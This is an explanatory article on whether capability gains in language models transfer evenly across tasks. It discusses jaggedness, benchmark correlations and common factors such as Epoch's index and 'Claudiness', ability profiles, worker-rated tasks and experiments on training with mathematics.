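# Do gains in language model capability transfer evenly across tasks, or do some skills lag because of architecture?

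## What does it mean for a capability gain to transfer?

People use the same general language model for very different work, such as writing proofs, building software, tutoring and drafting letters. Each generation of models usually does better than the last, but not by the same amount on every task. Models have improved so much at mathematics that they now solve famous open problems, and people disagree about what this implies for other skills, such as explaining a subject at length, designing software or following a long list of instructions exactly. Researchers use "transfer" to mean improvement on one kind of task that comes from progress or training on another. People also use it for looser claims, and evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support another.

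### How developers build and train a language model

Nearly all language models use the same network design, the transformer. Text enters as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and the network turns every token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position draw information from earlier positions, giving more weight to the relevant ones, and further arithmetic transforms the result. After the last layer, the network gives a probability to every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the layers again. The model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Architecture means this fixed design, including the way the network reads text as tokens and writes one token at a time. It does not include the weights, which are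 the billions of numbers in the network that are set during training.

Training begins with pretraining on an enormous body of text. The objective, in the notation of *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), is to maximise the sum over all positions t of log P(x_t | x_0, …, x_{t−1}), the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A token the model rated at 50% lowers the sum by about 0.7, and one it rated at 1% lowers it by 4.6. The formula doesn't refer to any particular skill, so skills enter training through the choice of text.

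Most leading developers keep that choice secret, but the Allen Institute for AI discloses it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for a family of models with up to 32 billion weights. The institute pretrained the largest model on 5.5 trillion tokens, then trained it in two shorter stages, first on text picked to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then on long documents. These three stages took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors, and everything afterwards took nine days.

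A pretrained model can continue text but makes a poor assistant. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate example answers. The Olmo team used about 2.25 million of these for its 32-billion-weight reasoning model, a third of them from a single collection of mathematics problems. Many developers then add preference tuning, which trains the model towards the better of two answers to the same request.

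In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, by contrast, the model produces its own answers and a program marks them. *DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating practice problems, describes how the program compares mathematical results with known answers and runs tests on code. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and training maximises the average reward, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. A common version samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If two answers out of eight pass, the average is 0.25, so those two score 0.75 above it and training makes them more likely. If all eight fail, their rewards are equal and the comparison gives the model nothing to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of such runs, describes a reward stuck at zero as one of the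 first failures to expect. The method therefore needs a task that a program can mark and a model that already succeeds at it sometimes.

This kind of training also changed how models answer. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2025), describes how models trained with automatic checking spontaneously began to break problems into intermediate calculations and go back over their steps. These written steps are called reasoning text, or chain of thought. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, illustrates them with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A model that answers immediately gives a sugar cube, while one that first writes out candidates lists a pencil and a candle, rejects them, and answers with a coffee bean.

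### Where "jagged" comes from

Uneven ability is usually called "jagged", a term that comes from an experiment on management consultants that is now out of date as evidence about AI. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group in the spring of 2023. Some worked without AI, some with GPT-4, and some with GPT-4 and a short course in prompting it. OpenAI's GPT-4 was then the most capable model. On 18 realistic tasks within GPT-4's abilities, consultants with the model completed 12.2% more tasks than those without it, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher. On a business problem chosen because it lay outside those abilities, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely than those without it to reach a correct solution.

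The researchers called the boundary a "jagged technological frontier" because tasks that seem about equally difficult can fall on either side of it. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, compared it to an invisible wall. In his example, relayed by NAB Show, a sonnet and a poem of exactly 50 words look equally hard but were on opposite sides. The experiment showed that such a boundary existed, but it did not show how common tasks outside it were, because the researchers deliberately chose one that was. It also measured people working with a model rather than the model alone.

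The frontier has moved a long way since then. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave basic mathematics as an example of a task that looks easy for a machine but that some models could not do. Mollick's later essay *The Shape of AI* puts very hard mathematics inside the frontier, with simple visual puzzles and running a vending machine still outside. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed mathematics that needs novel insight among the things AI could not do, but models can now do that too. According to Digital Fluency, *Organization Science* published the consultant study only in March 2026, so the findings carry a recent date even though they are about GPT-4.

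*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind paper (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), defines jaggedness relative to people. A model counts as smooth if it is better than people by the same amount at everything, or worse by the same amount. Jaggedness therefore describes skill levels at one moment, while transfer concerns how those levels change, so a very jagged model can still improve at the same pace in every skill. In *Straight lines on graphs*, the blogger joelbkr proposes roughly this picture, with different levels and one common slope, as a starting point rather than literal truth.

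### Three questions that people run together

Researchers can test whether scores rise together across models by computing the correlation between many models' scores on two tests. But newer models tend to be built with more computing power, more data and better methods, so almost any two scores will correlate to some degree, even if the skills they measure have no influence on each other.

In the strict sense, a capability gain transfers when training on one skill causes gains in another. Researchers can test this by adding training on the first skill to one of two copies of a model, then comparing both copies on the second skill. The Olmo team ran small experiments of this kind to choose their fine-tuning data. They began with 100,000 reasoning examples and added up to 100,000 of another type. When the added examples taught precise instruction-following, the score on a test of that skill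 rose from 35.7 to 70.4. The effects on other skills were uneven. The score on a broad test of academic knowledge rose from 52.4 to 64.1, while mathematics barely changed (74.6 to 74.5) and the score on a programming test fell from 35.4 to 25.0.

More data alone does not explain the knowledge gain, because a multilingual set of up to the same size raised the score on that test only to 54.4. Part of the gain may still come from following the answer format better, which would raise the score without adding knowledge.

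One score can predict another without any transfer between the skills, as long as the same factors keep driving both. Conversely, training on one skill may improve another, but by amounts that vary too much between models for the first score to predict the second. The proper test of a forecasting rule is to predict scores for models not used to fit it and report the errors. The hardest forecasts are those that use test scores to predict performance in real work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful a system turns out to be.

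### Rising together while drifting apart

The answers can differ widely, as this invented example shows. Suppose five successive generations of a model score as follows, out of 100, on tests of two skills.

| Generation | Skill A | Skill B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| 4 | 70 | 25 | 45 |
| 5 | 90 | 30 | 60 |

The rank correlation compares the order of the generations on the two tests. Its formula is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of generations and d is the difference between a generation's rank on A and its rank on B. Every generation has the same rank on both, so every d is zero and the correlation is 1, even though the gap has grown from zero to 60 points. Even a perfect correlation therefore doesn't show whether the weaker skill is keeping up.

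The scores in this table lie on the line B = 7.5 + 0.25 × A, so a line fitted to the first four generations would have predicted the fifth generation's B score exactly from its A score. The table doesn't show why the two scores rose together. Training on A may have raised B a little each time, or larger networks may have raised both. It is also possible that one team worked on A and a smaller team worked on B with entirely separate data, in which case B would have improved just as much without any work on A.

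The gap in points can also mislead, because tests have maximum scores. If both trends continued, A would reach 100 in the sixth generation, with the gap at 65 points. After that, the gap would shrink by five points a generation only because the score on A could not rise any further.

Something like this shows up in a real calculation. Morris and colleagues measure jaggedness by expressing each score as a number of standard deviations above or below the human average, capping extreme values, and taking the standard deviation of the results across tasks. In their example, which uses a mathematics competition and a set of visual puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 above the human average in mathematics and 1.02 below it on the puzzles, giving an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 above and 0.47 above, and the index fell to 0.91. The newer model looks much smoother, but there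 was far less room for improvement in mathematics than on the puzzles. The competition has only 15 questions and the older model already averaged 13.2, so a perfect score would have added about half a standard deviation, while the puzzles left room for more than two and a half. Morris and colleagues offer the figures as an illustration of the method, and they are too few to show that models in general are getting smoother.

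### Four candidate explanations for uneven gains

Skills may overlap only partly. Researchers who compare many benchmark scores often find a common factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation, but a skill that depends only weakly on this factor will gain little when it rises. One sign of this would be that models keep the same relative strengths and weaknesses as they improve overall. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) found such a pattern across AI systems. Their overall levels differed, but nearly all were relatively strong in language and factual memory and relatively weak in planning and instrumental reasoning. This evidence is only suggestive, because developers also share architectures, sources of text and ideas about what to train for, which could produce the same pattern.

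A second explanation for uneven gains is what developers train for. In *2025 LLM Year in Review* (December 2025), Karpathy wrote that models "spike" in ability near the domains where automatic checks make rewards possible. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) formalizes this idea in a theory where training has a finite budget, so effort spent on one skill leaves less for others unless they share enough structure to benefit too.

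In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) trained small networks on an artificial task where the right answer is always known. Each board had five slots, each holding a total, and the networks had to make a prediction that depended on the total in slot 1 and on earlier boards. After training, a simple readout of the network's internal state recovered the slot-1 total 97–98% of the time and the other totals 5–10% of the time. The networks had learned what the task needed and little else. They were tiny and were not transformers, and Tsiokos leaves open whether large systems behave the same way.

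Olmo 3 (Ettinger and colleagues) reports evidence from a model of more realistic size, with 32 billion weights, whose reinforcement learning was extended from 750 steps to 2,300. The model's score rose from 47.6 to 68.1 on a test of exact instruction-following and from 72.5 to 78.1 on a mathematics competition, but fell from 74.2 to 69.1 on a test of general chat marked by another model. That drop is about four times the usual variation between repeat runs of the chat test. The architecture stayed the same throughout, so training alone can produce uneven gains, though this doesn't show that training produces all of them.

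Architecture could still set limits that no training removes. A transformer performs a fixed number of layers of computation per token, commits to its text one token at a time, has a bounded context window and normally keeps its weights unchanged while in use. Each of these could plausibly hurt a book-length explanation more than a short proof. Morris and colleagues go further and call jaggedness a structural property of current architectures and of how developers scale them, but the support they cite is thin. They cite a debate about abilities that appear suddenly in larger models, and work from 2013 on blind spots in neural networks, which predates the transformer by four years. Neither compares architectures. A convincing case would show a weakness that persists under very different training and shrinks when the architecture changes.

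Finally, some of the unevenness may come from how skills are measured. Tests go out of date, leak into training data or cover a narrow slice of a skill, and their scales are not comparable. In the invented example, suppose that each test item has ten independent steps, all of which must be right. Skill A's rise from 10 to 90 then means that accuracy on a single step rose from 79% to 99%, while skill B's rise from 10 to 30 means an increase from 79% to 89%. The final scores for the two skills are 60 points apart on whole items but only 10 points apart on single steps. Both gaps are correct. Someone who needs finished work cares about whole items, but single-step accuracy may be a better guide to how much the model has learned.

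These explanations can all be true at once, but differences in training and differences in measurement are especially hard to separate. Skills that are easy to check automatically are easy both to reward in training and to test, so the most heavily trained skills also tend to have the most reliable scores. Long explanations and software designs are hard to check this way. When models appear to lag on them, the models may be worse at these tasks or the available tests may be worse at detecting improvement, and it takes careful human grading to tell which.

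## Do scores on different benchmarks rise together?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers publish results on many benchmarks with each new model. Google's release of Gemini 3, for example, included a table of results on nineteen. Together these tables cover hundreds of models, so they are the easiest place to check whether mathematics scores rise together with scores on other skills.

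Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, calculated the rank correlation between every pair of 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.73, so models that rank high on one benchmark usually rank high on the others. When Epoch grouped the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, the median correlation was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories. (Epoch's notes on method swap these two figures and give the number of benchmarks as 15, probably by mistake.) The difference is small, so a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on a benchmark from another category almost as well as on one from the same category.

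The correlation for any one pair of benchmarks is a rough estimate, because some pairs may have only five models in common. With five models, swapping two neighbours in one ranking lowers a perfect correlation to 0.9, and swapping another two neighbours lowers it to 0.8.

### How Epoch turns many scores into one

A single benchmark is useful only for a while. As Epoch AI points out, a bad model and a terrible one both score near 0%, and a good model and an excellent one both score near 100%, so a benchmark can compare only the models in between. To follow progress for longer, Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula behind it:

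expected score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the capability of model m, which Epoch publishes as the model's index value. D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b on the same scale. The slope α_b sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise when capability is near its difficulty, and e is about 2.718. When capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. As capability rises, the expected score follows an S-shaped curve from near 0% to near 100%.

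Epoch illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Scores would therefore rise unevenly even if models had only one ability.

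Epoch observes only the scores, so it has to estimate capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. This works because some models took more than one benchmark. Suppose models A and B took an old benchmark, and B and C took a newer one. B's results on the two benchmarks help show how much harder the newer one is, which puts A and C on one scale even though they never took the same test. Epoch's program looks for the values that best reproduce all the scores at once. Epoch reports a range of plausible values for each model. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch doesn't give the program release dates, computing power or developers.

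The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper by Epoch and Google DeepMind. Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted an earlier version of the method to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of what a complete table would hold. They used one number per model for simplicity, though they say it can't really capture what a model can do. The formula still fit fairly well, accounting on average for 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. The researchers fitted the formula to these same scores, so the percentages don't measure how well it forecasts new ones.

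Some of the prediction errors followed a pattern. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the two developers had optimised for different things.

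Epoch also publishes versions of the index for mathematics and for software engineering alone. These can't show whether the two fields are improving at the same rate because, as Epoch AI explains in *Domain-specific ECI*, it rescales each version so that the same two models again score 130 and 150, which makes every field appear to rise at the same overall rate. The versions can still show that a particular model is strong at mathematics for its general level, or that one field made a sudden jump.

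### The common factor and "Claudiness"

Epoch's formula assumes a single ability. Researchers often look for a common factor with principal component analysis because it doesn't make that assumption. The analysis treats each model as a point, with one coordinate for each benchmark, and finds the direction in which the points spread out most, called the first component. A model's position along this direction is a weighted sum of its scores. The second component is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. If all the benchmarks measured one ability plus a little noise, the first component would account for nearly all the variance.

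Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the first principal component accounted for about half the variance in benchmark scores. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) down to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics), so a model that scores high on this component tends to do well across the benchmarks. When Epoch compared these results with the same analysis of random data of the same shape, the first component was far larger than chance would produce, the second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise.

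The other half of the variance may still reflect real skills. Many scores were missing, and Epoch filled the gaps using results from the five most similar models, which would tend to strengthen any existing pattern. A narrow skill that only a few benchmarks test would be hard to detect in such data.

The second component has positive weights on simulated office work (0.42), two tests of operating a computer (0.37 and 0.35) and a factory-building game (0.33). It has negative weights on questions about videos (−0.35), visual physics puzzles (−0.28) and FrontierMath Tier 4 (−0.26). Models that score high on it are therefore relatively strong at agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch named the component "Claudiness".

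These were models from 2024 and 2025, and the pattern has since changed a little. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that newer Claude models are still better at software than their general level suggests. In mathematics, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both scored within one point of their general index values, while earlier models had larger gaps.

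### A shared trend can produce the correlation

The general improvement of newer models can by itself produce a strong correlation between scores on two tests. Suppose a model scores T + A on one test and T + B on the other, where T depends only on the model's generation, and A and B are strengths independent of each other and of T. If T has a variance of 4 across all models and A and B have a variance of 1 each, then each score has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5. The scores share only T, so their covariance is 4 and their correlation is 4/5 = 0.8. Within one generation, T is the same for every model, so the correlation is 0.

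Within a generation, a model's score on one skill would not predict its score on the other, but principal component analysis of the pooled scores would not reveal this. The two components would have variances of 9 and 1, so the first would account for 90% of the total variance.

Epoch AI warns that its own correlations have this problem. The evaluator METR's time-horizon results run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those on other benchmarks. Even a short range of release dates can affect the correlations. According to Epoch AI, the highest index value has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and two years at that rate is more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

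In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) tried to remove the time trend from real benchmark scores. The data covered 19 models released up to 2025 and five benchmarks, which tested general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance. Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance above or below it. The first component still accounted for 77% of the variance, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive, averaging 0.71. Release date therefore explains part of the common factor, but far from all of it.

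Models released at the same time still differ in size and in how much their developers spent on them. A large, expensive model will usually beat a small one at everything, so the 77% may partly reflect these differences. Removing the trend over time can also remove real transfer. If better mathematics training made each new generation better at programming, that gain would be part of the rise over time that Krakauer's lines remove.

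Scores on the competition mathematics test rose by 34 percentage points a year, almost four times as fast as scores on the general-knowledge test, which rose by 9. Part of this difference comes from general-knowledge scores levelling off near their maximum. The two tests still rank models similarly.

Krakauer also argues that the common factor has weakened. The first component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77% among those released in the following six months. Krakauer attributes the drop to developers starting to specialise. Each period had only seven models with complete scores, so one or two unusual models could account for much of the change.

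### One deep ability, or many that developers improve together

If the common factor is not just a trend, it could have two different causes, which Epoch calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so anything that raises it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent case, models have many separate abilities, and a developer must do unrelated work to improve each one. Scores still rise together because developers do all that work for customers who want models that can do everything.

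AI capability has looked narrow at some times and general at others. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early language models were trained only to predict web text, yet they beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

The two cases imply opposite results if a developer works only on mathematics, but developers rarely do that. They usually improve a model in many ways at once, so their published scores look much the same in either case. Epoch sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent case, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. That gap later narrowed, but this doesn't favor either case, because extra work on mathematics or transfer from coding could have caused it.

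Epoch suggests testing models on unusual tasks that developers haven't trained them for and checking whether the results follow the common factor. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data. People also pay more attention to new benchmarks on which the top models do badly, which would bias the choice of tests. Controlled training experiments, like the Olmo team's, are a more direct test.

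Psychologists have had a similar argument about people for over a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general intelligence, g, to explain it. In tests of people, the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance. Krakauer distinguishes g as a statistical pattern, which few people dispute, from g as a single capacity that causes the pattern. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the pattern could arise without such a capacity, because different tests draw on overlapping sets of small processes. If there are 100 unrelated, equally important small skills and each test uses a random 50 of them, two tests will share about 25, and their scores will correlate at about 0.5.

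Thomson's explanation lies between Epoch's two cases. If it is right for language models, training on mathematics helps another task only to the extent that both use the same small skills. Writing a proof might share many of these skills with writing a program but few with patiently explaining something to a beginner. The common factor would look the same whether or not Thomson's explanation is right.

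Krakauer looked for narrower groups of skills by subtracting the first component and correlating what remained. Competition mathematics and graduate science were still positively correlated (0.59), as were school mathematics and programming (0.53), while school mathematics and graduate science were strongly negatively correlated (−0.80). The subtraction itself produces negative correlations. All five benchmarks had almost the same weight in the first component, so each model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above average on one has to be below average on others. With five benchmarks, this forces the average correlation to about −1/4, and Krakauer found −0.24. The groupings may be real, but the negative average does not support Krakauer's view that the negative values are trade-offs, in which a model gains one skill at the expense of another.

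### Describing models by several abilities

One index value also can't describe people and models together. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. In August 2026, researchers outside Epoch extended the index to four abilities. They weighted each ability by how much a benchmark depends on it, added the results, and used the same S-shaped curve to turn the total into a score. A strong ability could therefore make up for a weak one.

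The four abilities identified were abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and older question-answering tests. FrontierMath fell mainly under scientific knowledge and reasoning, and SWE-Bench Pro, a software test, under agentic work. The best models did better than every group of human experts on the science tests but worse than them on the puzzles. The four abilities together also predicted held-out scores much better than a single number did.

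This fit depends heavily on assumptions, however. The researchers had only about 6% of the possible scores, and at first, repeated runs gave different sets of abilities. The runs gave consistent results only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything, and that each new release in a model family probably improves on the last. The second assumption builds in some of the rise over time, so the fit is a poor test of whether skills improve together.

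*ADeLe*, short for "annotated demand levels", instead starts by rating what each task demands. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) sets out 18 scales, most of them for abilities such as logical reasoning or areas of knowledge such as natural science. Each scale runs from 0, meaning no demand, to 5 or more. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, and on a sample of them its ratings agreed well with those of five people.

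A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. The researchers measure it using only questions that place no higher demand on any other ability, so a failure probably reflects a lack of the ability being measured. The 2025 preprint of the same title, by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, reports that the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. Adding weaker or stronger models to the study would not change that score, but it can change every result of a principal component analysis.

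These profiles explain why one model can score very differently on tests that are all meant to measure reasoning. A small DeepSeek model had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that typically require levels of 2, 1 and 0 in these abilities. It scored 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems that require levels of about 4 or 5. It also scored slightly lower on GPQA (59.1%) than on the easier OlymMATH problems (61.8%), because GPQA requires more scientific knowledge, though less reasoning.

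A gain in one ability therefore helps only on tasks where that ability was holding the model back. Zhou and colleagues estimate that cutting this model's quantitative reasoning from 4.5 to 3 would hardly change its GSM8K score, but cutting it to 1 would change it a lot. Likewise, further progress in quantitative reasoning would do little for a task that the model fails because it lacks the necessary knowledge.

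To predict results on new tasks, Zhou and colleagues train a separate program for each model on that model's past successes and failures, using the demand ratings and how easy each question is to guess. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, the predictions were right about 88% of the time for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. That figure is hard to judge without a baseline, since always predicting success would be right 80% of the time for a model that gets 80% of questions right. The more useful result is that the ratings beat other prediction methods by the widest margin on tasks and benchmarks not used in training.

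The 15 models in the Nature paper's main analysis are now old, but their ability profiles are still useful evidence about whether a single ability underlies all the scores. If one did, a change in size or training should have raised the whole profile together. Instead, knowledge depended mostly on model size, while models that write out reasoning text were better at logic, mathematics and learning new concepts, and, less expectedly, at understanding other people's beliefs and intentions.

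### Do gains at work arrive broadly?

Most benchmarks have answers that a program can mark, so they leave out much of what people do at work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge models on tasks from their own occupations. The MIT study covered 6,648 kinds of task, 41 models and more than 60,000 ratings. Workers rated each answer from 1 to 9, and a 7 or above meant a manager would accept it without edits. Models reached that standard 60% of the time.

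Mertens and colleagues wanted to know whether progress comes as "crashing waves", in which models quickly go from failing to succeeding at a narrow group of tasks, or as a "rising tide" that lifts most tasks gradually. They used the length of a task as their measure of difficulty and fitted this formula:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + β × log₁₀(T)

Here p is the chance that a worker accepts the answer, T is the time a person would need for the task, a sets the overall level, and β says how fast success falls as tasks get longer. A steep slope means that gains come in waves, because a small improvement then turns failure into success only for tasks near a certain length. The estimate of β was −0.27, so making a task ten times as long lowers a 60% success rate by only 6.6 percentage points. Mertens and colleagues found a slope of −1.08, four times as steep, in METR's data on software and research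 tasks. They think most of the difference comes from the tasks, since METR's tend to have one definite solution.

Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks, and by broadly similar amounts across occupations, with a few exceptions. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, success on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60% to more than 70%. Gains from model size were less even, since larger models beat smaller ones by more on short tasks than on long ones.

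The study also reports that the length of task models can do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. Each doubling reflects a small improvement, because success rates fall by only about two percentage points when task length doubles. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates, which rose about 8 to 10 points a year.

These human ratings of open-ended answers are the best evidence in this group that ordinary work improves broadly. They don't distinguish the deep case from the contingent one, because developers may have worked on all these occupations at once. The tasks were also limited to ones where a language model could plausibly save time. Each prompt contained everything the model needed, and answers could be at most 700 words. These limits exclude book-length explanations, changes to large software projects, and work that requires back-and-forth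 with other people.

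## Does training on mathematics improve other skills?

Several research groups have trained small open models on mathematics and then tested them on other tasks. The training usually helped with programming and science questions, but it did little for instruction-following and made it worse in some runs. Part of the measured gain came from models learning to answer in the format the tests expect, which is useful but isn't what people usually mean by transfer.

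### An audit of open models

The main study of this question began with an audit. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. They sorted twelve tests into three groups:

- The mathematics group contained MATH500, OlympiadBench and the 2024 and 2025 papers of AIME, an American competition.
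- The "other reasoning" group covered graduate-level science (GPQA), programming (LiveCodeBench), planning (ACPBench) and exams for healthcare specialists (HeadQA).
- The "non-reasoning" group covered conversations about a passage (CoQA), common sense about time (MC-TACO), spotting made-up information (HaluEval) and following instructions that a program can check (IFEval).

To compare models, they defined a Transferability Index:

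relative gain on a test = (score after training − score before) / score before

index for a group = 100 × (average relative gain in the group) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

An index of 50 means that scores on a group of tests improved half as much as mathematics scores, relative to their starting points. A negative index means the group's scores fell while mathematics scores rose.

Huan and colleagues published the index for 15 trained models. The nine trained by imitation (supervised fine-tuning) all had a negative index on the non-reasoning tests, while five of the six trained by reinforcement learning had a positive one. On the other reasoning tests, 14 of the 15 models had a positive index.

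The two methods did not start from comparable models, however. Seven of the nine imitation models began as finished assistants, which already followed instructions well, so their scores had a lot of room to fall. All six reinforcement learning models began as base models, which have had only pretraining. The only one of these base models that already did very well on IFEval fell from 83.8 to 59.8 after reinforcement learning.

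### The same problems, taught in two ways

Huan and colleagues removed this difference in a controlled experiment. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a base model with 14 billion weights, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. For imitation, a larger model wrote solutions, and the researchers kept those with correct final answers. One copy learned from solutions with long reasoning text, and another from solutions without it. For reinforcement learning, the model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and the reward depended only on whether the final answer was right.

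| Test | Base model | Reinforcement learning | Imitation, with reasoning text | Imitation, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 16.0 |
| AIME25 | 9.3 | 38.0 | 37.0 | 13.0 |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 77.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 33.8 | 25.0 | 22.7 |
| GPQA | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| ACPBench | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
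| HeadQA | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 | 35.0 |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 | 66.1 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

Reinforcement learning and imitation of reasoning text raised the AIME scores by similar amounts but had very different effects on other skills. Reinforcement learning raised the programming score by 11 points and IFEval by less than one, while imitation lowered programming by 8 points and IFEval by 27.

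The comparison still isn't perfectly even, because the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, was 50 times higher for imitation. The two methods don't need the same rate, but imitation might have done less damage at a lower one.

### One test supplies most of the index

For reinforcement learning, one test, CoQA, accounts for most of the substantial transfer suggested by the published index of 29.3% on the non-reasoning tests. The index is the average relative gain on those tests, 51.6%, divided by the average relative gain in mathematics, 175.9%. Scores rose by 182% on CoQA, 14% on HaluEval, 9% on MC-TACO and 1% on IFEval. CoQA makes up 88% of the total gain because its score started at only 10.0, and without it the index is 4.6%.

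ACPBench also largely determines the index for the other reasoning tests. Some of the paper's figures for this group are wrong too. The four scores after reinforcement learning average 51.0, not 60.0 as printed. The index should be 83.9% for reinforcement learning (printed as 79.6%) and 85.7% for imitation of reasoning text (printed as 68.6%), which puts imitation slightly ahead. Without ACPBench, the index falls to 15.0% for reinforcement learning and −0.5% for imitation.

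The basic problem with this index is that it divides by the starting score, so a tiny gain on a test that a model almost always fails can outweigh everything else. The smallest model in the audit, with 1.5 billion weights, went from 0.3 to 1.3 on CoQA and from 1.1 to 2.1 on HaluEval, and its scores on the other two non-reasoning tests fell. Yet its index on the non-reasoning tests is 104.5%, which would mean that training on mathematics improved its scores on them even more than its scores on mathematics.

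### Transfer, or learning to answer in the expected form?

A base model may be able to answer a question but never state the answer clearly, or may state it and then invent the next turn of the conversation. Automatic graders often mark such responses wrong, so any training that teaches the model to answer and stop should raise its score, whatever the subject.

The gain measured on ACPBench, a multiple-choice test, depended heavily on the base model's starting score. Huan and colleagues found a gain of 55 points, but from a starting score of 10.7, which is probably worse than guessing. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeated much of the experiment with the same mathematics data, and in its set-up the same base model scored 54.3 before any training. Reinforcement learning raised this to 66.1, a gain of 12 points.

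CoQA scores again moved differently from those on the other non-reasoning tests. In the new runs, CoQA rose from 11.8 to 53.6, while IFEval fell from 66.2 to 59.6 and HaluEval from 35.8 to 29.1. The Transferability Index calculated from these scores, using a different fourth mathematics test, is about 125% with CoQA and about −1% without it.

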